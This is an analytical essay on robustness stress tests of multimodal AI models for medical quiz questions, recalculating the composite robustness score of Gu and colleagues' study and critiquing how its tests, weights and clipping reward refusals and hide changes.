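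GSM-IC has the opposite weakness, because some of its sentences are plainly out of place. *DIMSUM* (2025), a study of discourse structure in mathematics problems, excludes GSM-IC from its tests for this reason, noting that mentioning a brother's shoe size makes the text "kind of incoherent at least very awkward". Even the sentence about Claire's father is odd. If he was three times as old as Jessica twenty years ago, he was 12 then and became a father at 14. Someone who worked this out might suspect they had misread the problem.

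The assumption that every fact in a problem is relevant can't explain the whole effect. Off-topic sentences in GSM-IC lowered the accuracy of code-davinci-002 from 95.0% to 80.7%, although few readers would think that a shoe size affects the price of a fairground ride. Shi and colleagues also tried telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information", which removes the reason for the assumption. Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. The model may have followed the instruction poorly, but if it had only misunderstood the rules, the instruction should have helped more. The random documents that Lee and colleagues added to competition problems are also hard to mistake for part of the question.

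The best way to check whether a model's drop in accuracy on a particular test comes from the altered problems themselves is to have people solve them without seeing the intended answers. One group could solve the originals and another the altered versions, so that nobody sees the same problem twice. If people's accuracy falls as much as the model's, the altered problems may be misleading or simply harder. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children and even adults less accurate, so requiring no drop at all is too strict a standard for human-like performance.

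Checking the items takes less work but is weaker, because a checker who knows the intended answer may overlook another reasonable reading. Building problems from a formal structure has a similar limit. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generate problems from graphs of the reasoning steps and add controlled amounts of irrelevant context in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* The graph can show which facts the solution needs, but not how a person would interpret the finished text.

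Pan and colleagues had two physicians review 100 MedQA questions for each of three kinds of alteration. The physicians judged 96% of the inverted questions, 97% of those with impossible values and 86% of those with extra options valid. Pan and colleagues describe the MedQA questions with narrative distraction as effectively 100% valid because of how the attacker makes them. Physicians who reviewed the HealthBench versions accepted 97%.

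Even a small share of invalid questions can add up when an attacker has several attempts. If 4% of altered questions were invalid, independently in each of five rounds, about 18% of the original questions would produce at least one invalid version. A model that answered every valid question correctly could then appear to fail on up to 18% of the original questions. The attacker's own validity check should reduce this figure, which is already far below 94%.

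## Five stress tests of medical question answering

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran necessity, invariance and substitution tests on the same group of models, using medical quiz questions with images. The team, led by Microsoft Research, posted the study in September 2025 and revised it in October and December. *Nature Medicine* published it in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The figures below are from the October 2025 version.

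The questions come from the Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and a similar series in the journal JAMA. A typical NEJM question in the study consists of a picture, the text "What is the diagnosis?" and five diseases to choose from.

| Test | Change | Questions | What a sound model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the image | 1,141 from JAMA, 743 from NEJM | Depends on whether the question needs the image |
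| 2 | Remove the image | 175 from NEJM that need it | Declines, or scores about 20% |
| 3 | Reorder the options | The same 175 | Keeps its answer if it has the image |
| 4 | Replace one to four wrong options, or change one to "Unknown" | The same 175 | Improves if it has the image, because the wrong options are easier to rule out |
| 5 | Replace the image with one that supports a wrong option | 40 from NEJM | Moves to the new answer |

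Tests 3 and 4 were run both with and without the images, and the two conditions often gave opposite results. A sixth test, of the models' written reasoning, revealed faults that included correct answers justified by features that were not in the image.

### Image removal on two benchmarks

The first two tests gave these accuracies:

| Model | JAMA, image | JAMA, no image | NEJM, image | NEJM, no image | 175 questions, image | 175 questions, no image |
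|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | 74.9% | 79.9% | 65.0% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 80.9% | 67.0% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 78.4% | 75.9% | 66.5% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 37.3% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

Without images, GPT-5 lost a net 42 correct answers on JAMA and 99 on NEJM, the smaller set. If the written case is enough to find the answer, even a model that reads both text and images well would lose little, so the small loss on JAMA doesn't show that GPT-5 ignores JAMA's images.

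GPT-4o had the smallest drop of the five models on JAMA (1 point) and the largest on NEJM (30 points). Gu and colleagues attribute its 3.4% score on the 175 questions to frequent refusals, which probably account for much of its NEJM drop as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 10 points on JAMA, while the four OpenAI models lost between 1 and 4. Gemini may have relied more on the images or declined to answer more often, but accuracy alone doesn't show which.

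The NEJM results also exclude 204 of the full set's 947 questions, because the test used only the 743 that passed the models' content filters, which block graphic clinical images. A model might depend more, or less, on these images than on the others.

### How clinicians rated the benchmarks

To explain why JAMA and NEJM gave such different results, Gu and colleagues had three board-certified clinicians rate what each benchmark demands. The clinicians scored every benchmark from 1 to 3 on ten scales, and the study used their median score. Five scales cover reasoning, such as the number of steps and the amount of uncertainty. The other five cover the image, such as how closely one must look at it. On one of these, a benchmark gets 1 if a clinician could answer without the image and 3 if the image is essential.

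| Benchmark | Reasoning demands | Visual demands |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM | High | High |
| JAMA | Substantial | Low, mostly solvable from text |
| VQA-RAD, PMC-VQA, MIMIC-CXR | Low | Dependent on the image |
| OmniMedVQA | Low | Low |

The clinicians agreed fairly well. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, ranged from 0.67 for visual detail to 0.90 for whether the text is enough. But these values are imprecise because the clinicians rated whole benchmarks rather than individual questions, and there were only a handful of benchmarks (six in one part of the study and nine in another).

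The ratings fit the results of the image-removal test, since accuracy fell much further on NEJM than on JAMA. But they poorly predict how well models score. GPT-5 scored 80.9% on NEJM, which the clinicians rated high on both counts, and only 58.9% on PMC-VQA, which they rated low in reasoning. Models may have memorised NEJM questions, or PMC-VQA may contain more faulty ones. The ratings also describe what a clinician would need, whereas GPT-5 answered two-thirds of the NEJM questions correctly without the images that clinicians considered important.

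Gu and colleagues conclude that developers should report results separately for different kinds of benchmark instead of averaging them. Their own results support this. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 14 points on NEJM, but its chest X-ray reports scored lower on all five measures of similarity to radiologists' reports. Some of those measures reward similar wording, so part of the difference may be style, but GPT-5 also scored lower on a measure that checks which clinical findings the report mentions (0.140 against 0.153).

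### Questions that need the image

Removing images from a whole benchmark tests questions that need the image together with questions that don't. For the second test, Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed require the image and whose text gives no clue to the answer.

The selection largely worked. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 29 points on these questions, compared with 13 on NEJM as a whole. If all 175 questions are among the 743 and the results come from the same runs, the 175 account for 50 of the 99 correct answers GPT-5 lost, although they make up less than a quarter of the questions. On the other 568, it would then have scored about 85% with images and 77% without.

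GPT-5 still answered 66 of the 175 questions correctly without the image, while random guessing would get about 35. That is almost six standard errors above chance, so luck can't explain it. Even o4-mini, with 59 correct, was more than four standard errors above chance. Without the image, GPT-5 kept 38% of its margin over chance (17.7 of 46.3 points).

The study offers three possible explanations: some diseases are more often the right answer, some words tend to occur together, and models may have memorised questions and answers that are freely available online. The second test can't distinguish between them. The clinicians judged that the text contained no clue, but they could rule out only clues that a person would notice, and they may have overlooked some in the list of options.

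The models also had instructions to respond only with an option, and the prompt's standard wording referred to "the provided image". A model that named a disease was following the instructions, and GPT-4o broke them when it declined. Vohra's experiments showed how much a false claim about an attached image can affect some models. Allowing the models to decline would show whether GPT-5 answered because it had no better choice or because it did not detect that the image was missing.

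Gu and colleagues describe GPT-4o as the only model that consistently abstains, but in one of their three published examples it diagnosed a subdural haematoma, a bleed beside the brain, without being given an image. The right answer was a Chiari malformation.

### Reordering, with and without the image

The third and fourth tests changed the options of the same 175 questions. The table gives accuracy for both.

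| Model and condition | Unchanged | Reordered | One option "Unknown" | All four wrong options replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no image | 37.7% | 32.0% | 42.9% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no image | 37.1% | 33.1% | 45.7% | 17.1% |
| o3, no image | 37.7% | 31.4% | 34.3% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini, no image | 33.7% | 33.7% | 42.3% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o, no image | 3.4% | 0.6% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, image | 66.3% | 70.9% | 71.7% | 90.9% |
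| Gemini 2.5 Pro, image | 67.4% | 70.3% | 69.7% | 92.6% |
| o3, image | 61.7% | 64.0% | 67.4% | 89.1% |
| o4-mini, image | 58.9% | 55.4% | 61.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o, image | 46.3% | 46.9% | 53.7% | 84.0% |

After reordering, GPT-5 got 10 fewer questions right without images and 8 more right with them. Gu and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the model relies on the format of the answers, and suggest that the rise may be random. But the two changes are almost the same size, and the rise is, if anything, slightly harder to explain by chance.

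Suppose that GPT-5 either knows an answer or guesses at random among five options, and guesses again after the reordering. Without images, it would know about 39 answers and guess the other 136. Guessing again would switch about 22 answers from right to wrong and 22 from wrong to right. The standard error of the net change is roughly the square root of the number of switches, here √44, or 6.6 questions, so a fall of 10 is about 1.5 standard errors. With images, the model guesses less, and only about 24 answers would switch. The standard error is then 4.9 questions, and a rise of 8 is about 1.6 standard errors, so neither result is clear evidence of an effect.

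The results for the other models are inconclusive. Without images, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 7 correct answers and o3 lost 11, but o4-mini lost none, although the study's text reports a drop for all models. GPT-4o went from 6 correct answers to 1, which may only mean that it refused more often. The drops in three strong models are suggestive, but a second random order or a repeat of the unchanged test would make them more convincing.

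If the drop is real, a preference for one letter is an unlikely cause. The right answers were spread about evenly over the letters, so a random reordering should, on average, hardly change the accuracy of a model with such a preference. A model that remembered the original letter could lose accuracy, because that letter would now belong to another disease. The three published examples without images show no sign of this, though three hand-picked questions can't rule it out elsewhere in the set. In 12 comparisons (those three questions for each of the four models other than GPT-4o), the model named the same disease after reordering in 10 cases and chose the same letter in none.

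The accuracies also don't show how many answers changed. Gu and colleagues claim in their abstract that leading systems "flip answers under trivial prompt changes", but they don't report a flip rate. With images, GPT-5's net gain of 8 could come from 8 changed results or several dozen.

### Replacing the wrong options

In the fourth test, the replacement options came from other questions in the same dataset. GPT-5's accuracy moved steadily in opposite directions in the two conditions:

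| Wrong options replaced | GPT-5, no image | GPT-5, image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

The fall to 20% without images is the clearest evidence of how the models were beating chance. In one question, the options are carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. All five can cause visible changes in the skin, so a reader can infer from the list what the missing picture probably shows, and someone who knows the diseases might guess which one makes the best quiz question. That hint disappears when the four wrong options are replaced with options from unrelated questions.

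Memorisation could produce the same result. The question is often only "What is the diagnosis?", so the list of options is the only part that could match a particular memorised item, and replacing the options removes that match. A tester could try to separate the two explanations by replacing each wrong option with another disease that looks similar. The model should then keep some of its advantage if it was inferring the answer from the options, but lose it if it had memorised the list.

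A general preference for diseases that are often the right answer seems less likely to be the main cause. Such a preference should still help when the wrong options are replaced with options from elsewhere, unless many of the replacements were right answers to other questions.

Gu and colleagues describe the fall as a "brittle dependency on dataset artifacts". This is a fair criticism of the dataset, and of any claim that 37.7% reflects an ability to read images. But the final score of 20% is not a fault in the model, because even a sound model would score at chance without the image or useful hints.

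The rise to 90.9% with images would be expected of a sound model too. It is easier to recognise a skin disease among four unrelated conditions than among four that resemble it, and the study acknowledges that the task became simpler. This perturbation isn't a proper invariance test, because it makes the question easier without changing the right answer.

The two conditions together provide the study's best evidence that the models use the images. With the original options, the image raised GPT-5's accuracy by 29 points. With all four wrong options replaced, it raised accuracy by 71 points, from chance level to 91%, and even GPT-4o reached 84.0% with images. The models could extract enough from most pictures to tell unrelated diseases apart, though this is only weak evidence about finer distinctions.

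### What a choice of "Unknown" is worth

Another version of the fourth test replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". Without an image, that is arguably the best answer, and the study's three published examples mark it as correct. In the results table, however, the original diagnosis is the correct answer in every version, so a model that always chose "Unknown" would score zero.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini gained 5 to 9 points without images. Gu and colleagues infer that the models treat "Unknown" as a weak wrong option to eliminate. The size of GPT-5's gain fits that explanation. If it could answer 22% of the questions without guessing, and guessed among the four options other than "Unknown" on the rest, it would score 41.7%, close to its actual score of 42.9%.

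The text reports a gain for all models, but o3 fell from 37.7% to 34.3%. It may have chosen "Unknown" on some questions, which would be better behaviour but would lower its score. The fall is only six questions, so it may also be noise. How often each model chose "Unknown" would show this directly and be more informative than accuracy.

Five of the 60 accuracies published for this test, including GPT-5's 29.2% and 24.3%, don't correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 175. They look like small misprints and don't affect the pattern.

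### Which answer counts after the image changes?

For the fifth test, Gu and colleagues chose 40 questions whose answers depend closely on visible features. They replaced each image with a similar-looking one from Google Image Search that showed one of the other diseases in the answer options, and reviewed each replacement by hand. They left the question and options unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, but how to interpret that drop depends on which answer is counted as correct.

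If the new answer is scored as correct, GPT-5 identified the disease in the new image about half the time, and a perfect model would have stayed near its original accuracy. If the old answer is scored as correct, then about half the time GPT-5 stuck to a diagnosis that the new image no longer supported. A perfect model would then score about zero, so GPT-5's accuracy should have fallen by more than 32 points.

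The October version describes the disease in the new image as "the intended correct answer", and its examples label that answer as the ground truth. The December version instead defines accuracy by the original answer. That definition doesn't fit the study's argument that accuracy drops because models fail to revise the diagnosis. Under the December definition, a model that revised every diagnosis correctly would have the largest drop.

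The examples allow a rough check. They show all five models' answers for nine substitute images, three for each of three questions. The last three columns count those answers.

| Model | Accuracy, original image | Accuracy, new image | New answer | Old answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
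| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% | 1 | 3 | 5 |

For the first four models, the published accuracy is closer to the share of new answers (33% to 56%) than to the share of old answers (22% to 33%). GPT-4o is the exception, but its published accuracy rose by 5 points. Under the December definition, that would mean it named the original disease more often after the picture of that disease was gone. With 40 questions this could happen by chance, but it would be odd. The published accuracy therefore more plausibly counts the new answer as correct, though only the models' answers to all 40 questions could confirm this.

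On that reading, the models did better than Gu and colleagues suggest when they write that the models "fail to revise predictions". If GPT-5 had given the same answers whatever the image showed, 83.3% of its answers would have been the old diagnosis, so it could have scored at most 16.7% on the new images. It actually scored 51.7%, so in at least 35% of cases it must have been right about both the original image and the new one. The same calculation gives at least 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29% for o3 and 9% for o4-mini.

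The remaining errors could come from ignoring the image or from misreading it. In the examples, the first four models missed the new disease 19 times. In 10 of those cases, they named a third disease instead of the old one, so they had apparently reacted to the change but reached the wrong diagnosis.

Some of the new images may be harder. NEJM's editors presumably picked the originals because they show a disease well, and a picture from a web search may be less typical. All five models answered Paget disease, a bone disorder, for an image that was supposed to show a cerebral aneurysm, so either they made the same mistake or the image was misleading. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may have changed, but they included no control for it. They could have replaced the original with another picture of the same disease, as Lotfinia and colleagues did with X-rays in their same-label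 swap, or had doctors answer the questions with the new images.

### Sample size, memorisation and newer models

The fifth test has 40 questions, but its published percentages are all multiples of 1/120. Gemini's 80.8%, for example, is 97 out of 120. Each question probably contributed three results, from repeated runs or from different substitute images. Those results aren't independent, so it is safer to use 40 as the sample size when estimating the error. If the two conditions are also treated as independent, GPT-5's 32-point drop has a standard error of about 10 points. The drop is real, but its size is uncertain, and a difference of a few points between two models' drops could easily be due to chance.

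The second, third and fourth tests use the same 175 questions, so they are not fully independent. An unusual feature of those questions, such as options that make the answer too easy to guess, would affect all three. The results also come mostly from one quiz, whose editors chose the pictures for their teaching value. Chang and colleagues note that the data in medical robustness tests don't always match routine clinical data in structure or completeness, and a picture with five possible diagnoses differs greatly from an ordinary patient record.

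Memorisation could affect almost every comparison. A model that has seen an NEJM picture with its answer may score well on the original image without being able to recognise the disease in another patient, and its accuracy will then drop in the fifth test. The replacement pictures also came from the web, so models may have seen some of them with their captions. New, unpublished images of the same diseases would be a stronger test.

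The study tested GPT-4o, from 2024, and four models from 2025, and developers had released newer ones by the time the journal published it. No one appears to have published a rerun of the five tests on 2026 models. The nearest evidence is a single case in *The Image Was Normal. AI Saw a Heart Attack* (Sinha, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), a post on the blog of the company Mercor. The image conflicted with the written history, and Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview followed the text. One such case shows that newer models can still make this kind of error, but not whether they make it less often than GPT-5 did.

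## How the medical robustness score is computed and what it conceals

Gu and colleagues combine their five tests into one robustness score for each model. The October 2025 version of the study gives the formula in an appendix and the accuracies needed to apply it in its tables. The text doesn't list the resulting scores, so the scores below are calculated from those tables.

### Five fragility values and their mean

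Each test gives a fragility value between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the test found no weakness. Subtracting it from 1 gives the robustness value for that test, and the composite score is the unweighted mean of the five:

robustness score = [(1 − f1) + (1 − f2) + (1 − f3) + (1 − f4) + (1 − f5)] / 5

The first fragility value is the accuracy drop after image removal, pooled over the two benchmarks:

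f1 = (1,141 × drop on JAMA + 743 × drop on NEJM) / (100 × 1,884)

The multipliers are the numbers of questions, so JAMA has 61% of the weight and NEJM 39%. Dividing by 100 turns percentage points into a fraction.

The second value uses the 175 questions that need the image. It measures how far a model's accuracy without the image exceeds the chance level of 20%:

f2 = (accuracy without images − 20) / 80

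Accuracy can exceed chance by at most 80 points, so a model that got every question right without seeing a picture would have a fragility of 1.

The third value is the drop after reordering the options, but only in the condition without images:

f3 = drop without images after reordering / 100

The fourth has three parts with different weights:

f4 = 0.5 × (drop without images when all four wrong options change) / 100
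+ 0.3 × (gain with images when all four wrong options change) / 100
+ 0.2 × (gain without images when one wrong option becomes "Unknown") / 100

The fifth is the drop after image substitution:

f5 = (accuracy on original images − accuracy on new images) / 100

Negative drops, gains and excesses over chance count as zero throughout the score. This clipping applies separately to JAMA and NEJM in f1 and to each part of f4, so an improvement in one place never offsets a loss in another.

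The appendix gives no reason for the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They also keep f4 well below 1. Let b be a model's accuracy with images and t its accuracy without them, both as fractions. In the worst case, the model loses all of t in the first part and rises to 100% in the other two, which gives

largest possible f4 = 0.5t + 0.3(1 − b) + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.5 − 0.3(b − t)

A model that is at least as accurate with images as without them therefore can't have an f4 above 0.5, while f2 can reach 1. The five tests have equal weight in the mean, but one percentage point counts for very different amounts depending on where it occurs:

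| One percentage point of | Lowers the final score by |
|---|---|
| Drop on JAMA without images | 0.0012 |
| Drop on NEJM without images | 0.0008 |
| Excess over chance without images | 0.0025 |
| Drop after reordering, without images | 0.0020 |
| Drop without images, all wrong options replaced | 0.0010 |
| Gain with images, all wrong options replaced | 0.0006 |
| Gain without images, one option "Unknown" | 0.0004 |
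| Drop after image substitution | 0.0020 |

The weights of single questions differ even more. The substitution test has 40 questions and the first test has 1,884, yet each test makes up a fifth of the score, so one question in the substitution test counts about 47 times as much as one in the first.

### The calculation for GPT-5

| Test | Calculation | Fragility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Image removal | (1,141 × 3.68 + 743 × 13.33) / 188,400 | 0.075 |
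| 2. Questions that need the image | (37.71 − 20) / 80 | 0.221 |
| 3. Reordering | (37.71 − 32.00) / 100 | 0.057 |
| 4. Option replacement | 0.5 × 0.1771 + 0.3 × 0.2458 + 0.2 × 0.0515 | 0.173 |
| 5. Image substitution | (83.33 − 51.67) / 100 | 0.317 |

The five values add up to 0.843. Their mean is 0.169, so GPT-5 scores 0.83.

The formula for the fourth test has a separate baseline for the "Unknown" version, but the tables don't define that baseline. The calculation above uses the ordinary accuracy without images instead. A baseline 5 points higher or lower would change the final score by only 0.002.

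The table counts the same weakness twice. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy was 37.71%, or 17.71 points above chance, and that margin determines f2. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options, its accuracy fell by the same 17.71 points to 20%, and this fall is the first part of f4. Both figures measure how much the model could infer without the image, and together they account for 0.31 of the 0.843. The 37.71% baseline also enters the third test. If GPT-5 reached that baseline partly by luck on those 175 questions, its robustness would be lower in three of the five tests.

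The same steps give these values for all five models:

| Model | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | f5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.123 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.121 | 0 | 0.95 |
| o4-mini | 0.049 | 0.171 | 0 | 0.179 | 0.342 | 0.85 |
| o3 | 0.067 | 0.221 | 0.063 | 0.171 | 0.242 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.075 | 0.221 | 0.057 | 0.173 | 0.317 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.119 | 0.214 | 0.040 | 0.193 | 0.333 | 0.82 |

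Gu and colleagues plot robustness scores and ordinary benchmark scores as two lines in their first figure. The caption describes progress on the benchmarks and "increasing brittleness" under the stress tests. The calculated scores fit that description only because of GPT-4o, the only one of the five models from 2024. The scores of the four 2025 models are all within about 0.03 of each other.

Such small differences could be noise. Treating all the results as independent gives GPT-5's score a standard error of about 0.03. Most of that comes from the 40 questions in the substitution test and from the baseline without images, which is used in three tests. Comparing the models question by question might be more precise, but the published accuracies don't allow that, and they don't settle the order of the last four models. GPT-4o's lead of at least 0.09 is harder to explain by chance.

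### Why GPT-4o comes first

GPT-4o was less accurate than GPT-5 in every condition with images, including the perturbed ones. It got 46.9% right after reordering, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5, and 84.0% with all the wrong options replaced, compared with 90.9%. Yet GPT-4o's robustness score is 0.114 higher. The substitution test contributes 0.063 of that lead and the second test 0.044. The third and fourth tests together add 0.016, and the first reduces the lead by 0.010.

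In the substitution test, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. Clipping sets its fragility to zero, so it gets a perfect robustness value even though it got most of the new images wrong. GPT-5 got 51.7% of the same images right, but its accuracy had fallen from 83.3%, so its fragility is 0.317. A model's fragility can't exceed its starting accuracy. If GPT-4o had misread every new image, its fragility on this test (f5) would have been 0.367 and its composite score 0.87, still the highest of any model.

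The model's fragility value in the second test is zero because its refusals left it with only 3.4% accuracy, and the formula counts any accuracy below 20% as no fragility. A model that confidently named a wrong disease for every missing image would get the same perfect value on this test.

Refusals also reduce the next two values. Without images, GPT-4o got only six answers right, and it lost five of them when the options were reordered, which gives an f3 of 0.029. GPT-5 lost 10 of its 66 right answers. Its f3 is 0.057, twice as high, even though it kept 85% of its right answers and GPT-4o kept 17%.

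In the fourth test, GPT-4o's accuracy with images rose by almost 38 points when all the wrong options came from unrelated questions, the largest gain of the five models. The formula counts such gains as fragility, although a sound model would be expected to gain as well. This gain contributes 0.113 of GPT-4o's fragility score (f4) of 0.121.

A weaker model in the study, DeepSeek-VL2, shows how far low accuracy can help. Gu and colleagues dropped it from the third test because its outputs were consistently meaningless, so it has no composite score. It did complete the first test, with accuracies of only 38.2% on JAMA and 33.2% on NEJM when it had the images. Its f1 would be about 0.065, which is better than GPT-5's 0.075. (The comparison is approximate, since its NEJM result with images comes from the unfiltered set of 947 questions.)

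### Image removal counted in two directions

The first two tests both remove the image, but the first lowers a model's robustness score if its accuracy falls, while the second lowers the score if accuracy stays too high.

If both tests used the same questions, they would nearly cancel. Let A be a model's accuracy with images and x its accuracy without them, where x is at least 20. The sum of the two fragility values would be

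(A − x) / 100 + (x − 20) / 80 = A / 100 + x / 400 − 0.25

Ten more points of accuracy would raise this sum by 0.10 if gained with images, but by only 0.025 if gained without them. The pair would therefore be a weak measure of how much a model depends on the image, and a model better at reading images would look more fragile.

The published tests overlap only partly, so the cancellation is weaker. If the 175 questions are all among the 743 from NEJM, both tests apply to those 175 and only the first applies to the other 1,709. If GPT-5 got one more of the 175 right without the image, its f2 would rise by 0.0071 and its f1 would fall by 0.0005, so its composite score would fall. One more right answer without the image among the 1,709 would raise the score. For GPT-4o, an extra right answer would raise the score even on the 175, because the model could get 35 of them right before f2 rose above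 zero.

A composite score could reasonably include both an invariance test and a necessity test. But the score's first test uses almost all the questions in both benchmarks, including those that need the image. On those questions accuracy should fall, as in a necessity test, but f1 counts the fall as fragility. Restricting the first test to questions that clinicians consider answerable from the text would make it an invariance test and remove most of the conflict between the two kinds of test.

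### A model that refuses everything

Four hypothetical models show what the formula favours. Suppose every question in all five tests needs the image. The first model declines every question. The second and third are always right when they have the image, but without it the second guesses at random among the five options and the third declines. The fourth has memorised the original answer to every question and ignores the images. For all four, f3 and f4 are zero, apart from random variation in the guesses.

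The last column uses the December version's definition of the substitution test, which marks the original diagnosis as right.

| Imaginary model | f1 | f2 | f5 | Score | Score under the December definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines every question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right with the image, guesses without it | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Right with the image, declines without it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
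| Memorised answers, ignores images | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The model that never answers gets a perfect score because its accuracy stays at zero in every condition. The formula does not require any correct answers. A model that guessed at random on every question, with or without the image, would score nearly as well, at about 0.98 on average. Its score would be slightly below 1 because clipping keeps the chance drops in its accuracy but removes most of the chance gains.

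The second model uses images as well as one could ask and still loses 0.16, all of it on the first test. The third arguably behaves better, since it doesn't make up a diagnosis for a picture it hasn't been shown, but it scores lower because its accuracy falls to zero instead of 20%.

The assumption that every question needs the image is harsh, since clinicians rated JAMA as mostly solvable from text. Suppose instead that the second model could answer all the JAMA questions from the text alone, but none of the NEJM ones. Its f1 would be 0.32 and its score 0.94, about the same as GPT-4o's, though GPT-4o made many errors even with the images and this model would make none.

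The formula at least ranks the memorising model last under the October definition, but under the December definition that model would score higher than both models that read images perfectly. The robustness score is meaningful only if the substitution test counts the new diagnosis as correct.

A scoring rule from radiology prevents a model from earning a perfect score by declining every case. Under the rule described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a high-confidence right answer earns full points, a high-confidence wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" earns zero. The test covered 200 cases and 16 models, with a maximum of 2,000 points. Human experts scored 988.7 and the best AI model scored 758, both far above the zero a model would get for declining every case.

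The same rule can be applied to the 175 questions, with one point gained or lost per question, assuming GPT-5 was highly confident every time. With images, GPT-5 got 116 right and 59 wrong, for a total of 57. Without them, it got 66 right and 109 wrong, for a total of −43. A model that always declined would score zero in both conditions, which is worse than GPT-5 with the images and better without them. The rule would also rank the two perfect image readers correctly. Both would score 175 with the images, but without them the one that declined would score zero and the one that guessed would average −105. The rule works in both conditions because it scores the value of each answer, whereas the robustness score measures changes in accuracy and doesn't account for whether the accuracy was good to begin with.

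### JAMA and NEJM in one number

When Gu and colleagues removed the images, GPT-4o lost 1 point on JAMA and 30 on NEJM. Pooling the two benchmarks gives a drop of 12.3 points, which is far from the result on either. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 10 points on JAMA and 15 on NEJM, for a pooled drop of 11.9. The two models therefore have almost the same f1, although GPT-4o's drop comes almost entirely from NEJM and Gemini 2.5 Pro's comes from both benchmarks.

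The difference matters to someone choosing a model. A hospital whose cases usually come with a full written history would learn more from the JAMA result, where GPT-4o was the steadiest of the five models. A hospital that sends images with hardly any text would look at the NEJM result, and would need to find out how much of GPT-4o's drop came from refusals.

The weights add another arbitrary element. NEJM counts for 39% partly because the models' content filters excluded 204 of its questions. If all 947 had been usable and GPT-4o had lost the same share of them, its f1 would have been 0.140 instead of 0.123. Its robustness score would have changed by only 0.003, but the change would have come from a content policy unrelated to robustness.

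### Results that the formula leaves out

The third test had two conditions, but the score uses only the one without images. With images, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 4.6 points after reordering and o4-mini's fell by 3.4. Without images, o4-mini's accuracy didn't change, so its f3 is zero, the best of the five models. If the formula had used the condition with images, o4-mini would have been the only model with a loss. Its composite score would then be 0.84, and o3's would be 0.86. This difference isn't reliable evidence about either model, since o4-mini's drop amounts to six questions. But the condition with images is closer to actual use, because someone who asks about a scan will normally attach it.

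Clipping would still discard GPT-5's rise of 4.6 points if the formula included it, even though a gain also comes from changed answers.

Larger changes can also go in both directions. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) applied "emotional-semantic stress" to four models. GPT-5's performance index fell by 39.0%, from 6.53 to 3.98, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 39.7%, to 6.14. If relative drops were clipped at zero, GPT-5 would have a fragility of 0.39 and Gemini 3 Pro a fragility of zero, although their scores changed by about the same percentage. The mean of the two unclipped changes would be close to zero, which would hide both.

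The fourth test uses only the first and last steps of its series, so the first part of f4 is nearly the same for GPT-5 (0.089) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.100) even though their scores fell differently. Without images, GPT-5 lost 8.5 points when two wrong options were replaced and another 9.2 when the remaining two were. Gemini lost 1.7 points and then 18.3. GPT-5's advantage without images shrank gradually, while Gemini's mostly survived until at least three of the four familiar wrong options had been replaced. This difference may reflect how each model was guessing, but with 175 questions the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

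The score excludes both the sixth test, of written reasoning, and the effect of asking models to reason step by step. Asking them to do so lowered accuracy on both NEJM and VQA-RAD for every model except o4-mini, which gained between 2 and 5 points.

### Reading the score beside its parts

The best argument for the score is that Gu and colleagues published enough for anyone to recalculate the five values, see which test lowered a model's score and judge whether the reason is a fault. The study's first figure also shows a heatmap of the results by test next to the line of scores, so readers can use the score as a guide to the detailed results.

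A low score is more informative than a high one. Under the October definition, a model that reads every image correctly, and guesses or declines to answer without the image, can lose robustness only through f1, so it can't score much below 0.80 (random guessing adds a little noise). A score of 0.60 would be a clear sign of trouble, as it is for the imaginary model that memorised the answers. A score of 0.95 could come from excellent behaviour or from a model that hardly answers. None of the five real models scores below 0.80, so the score alone doesn't show whether their behaviour is sound.

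This limits the score to early screening. *Position*, a 2026 paper on clinical AI, argues that benchmarks are useful for finding candidate models but can't justify using one clinically. It notes that some systems with strong results on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark results have brought clinical benefits. The same argument applies to a robustness score, which is based on altered versions of the same benchmark questions.

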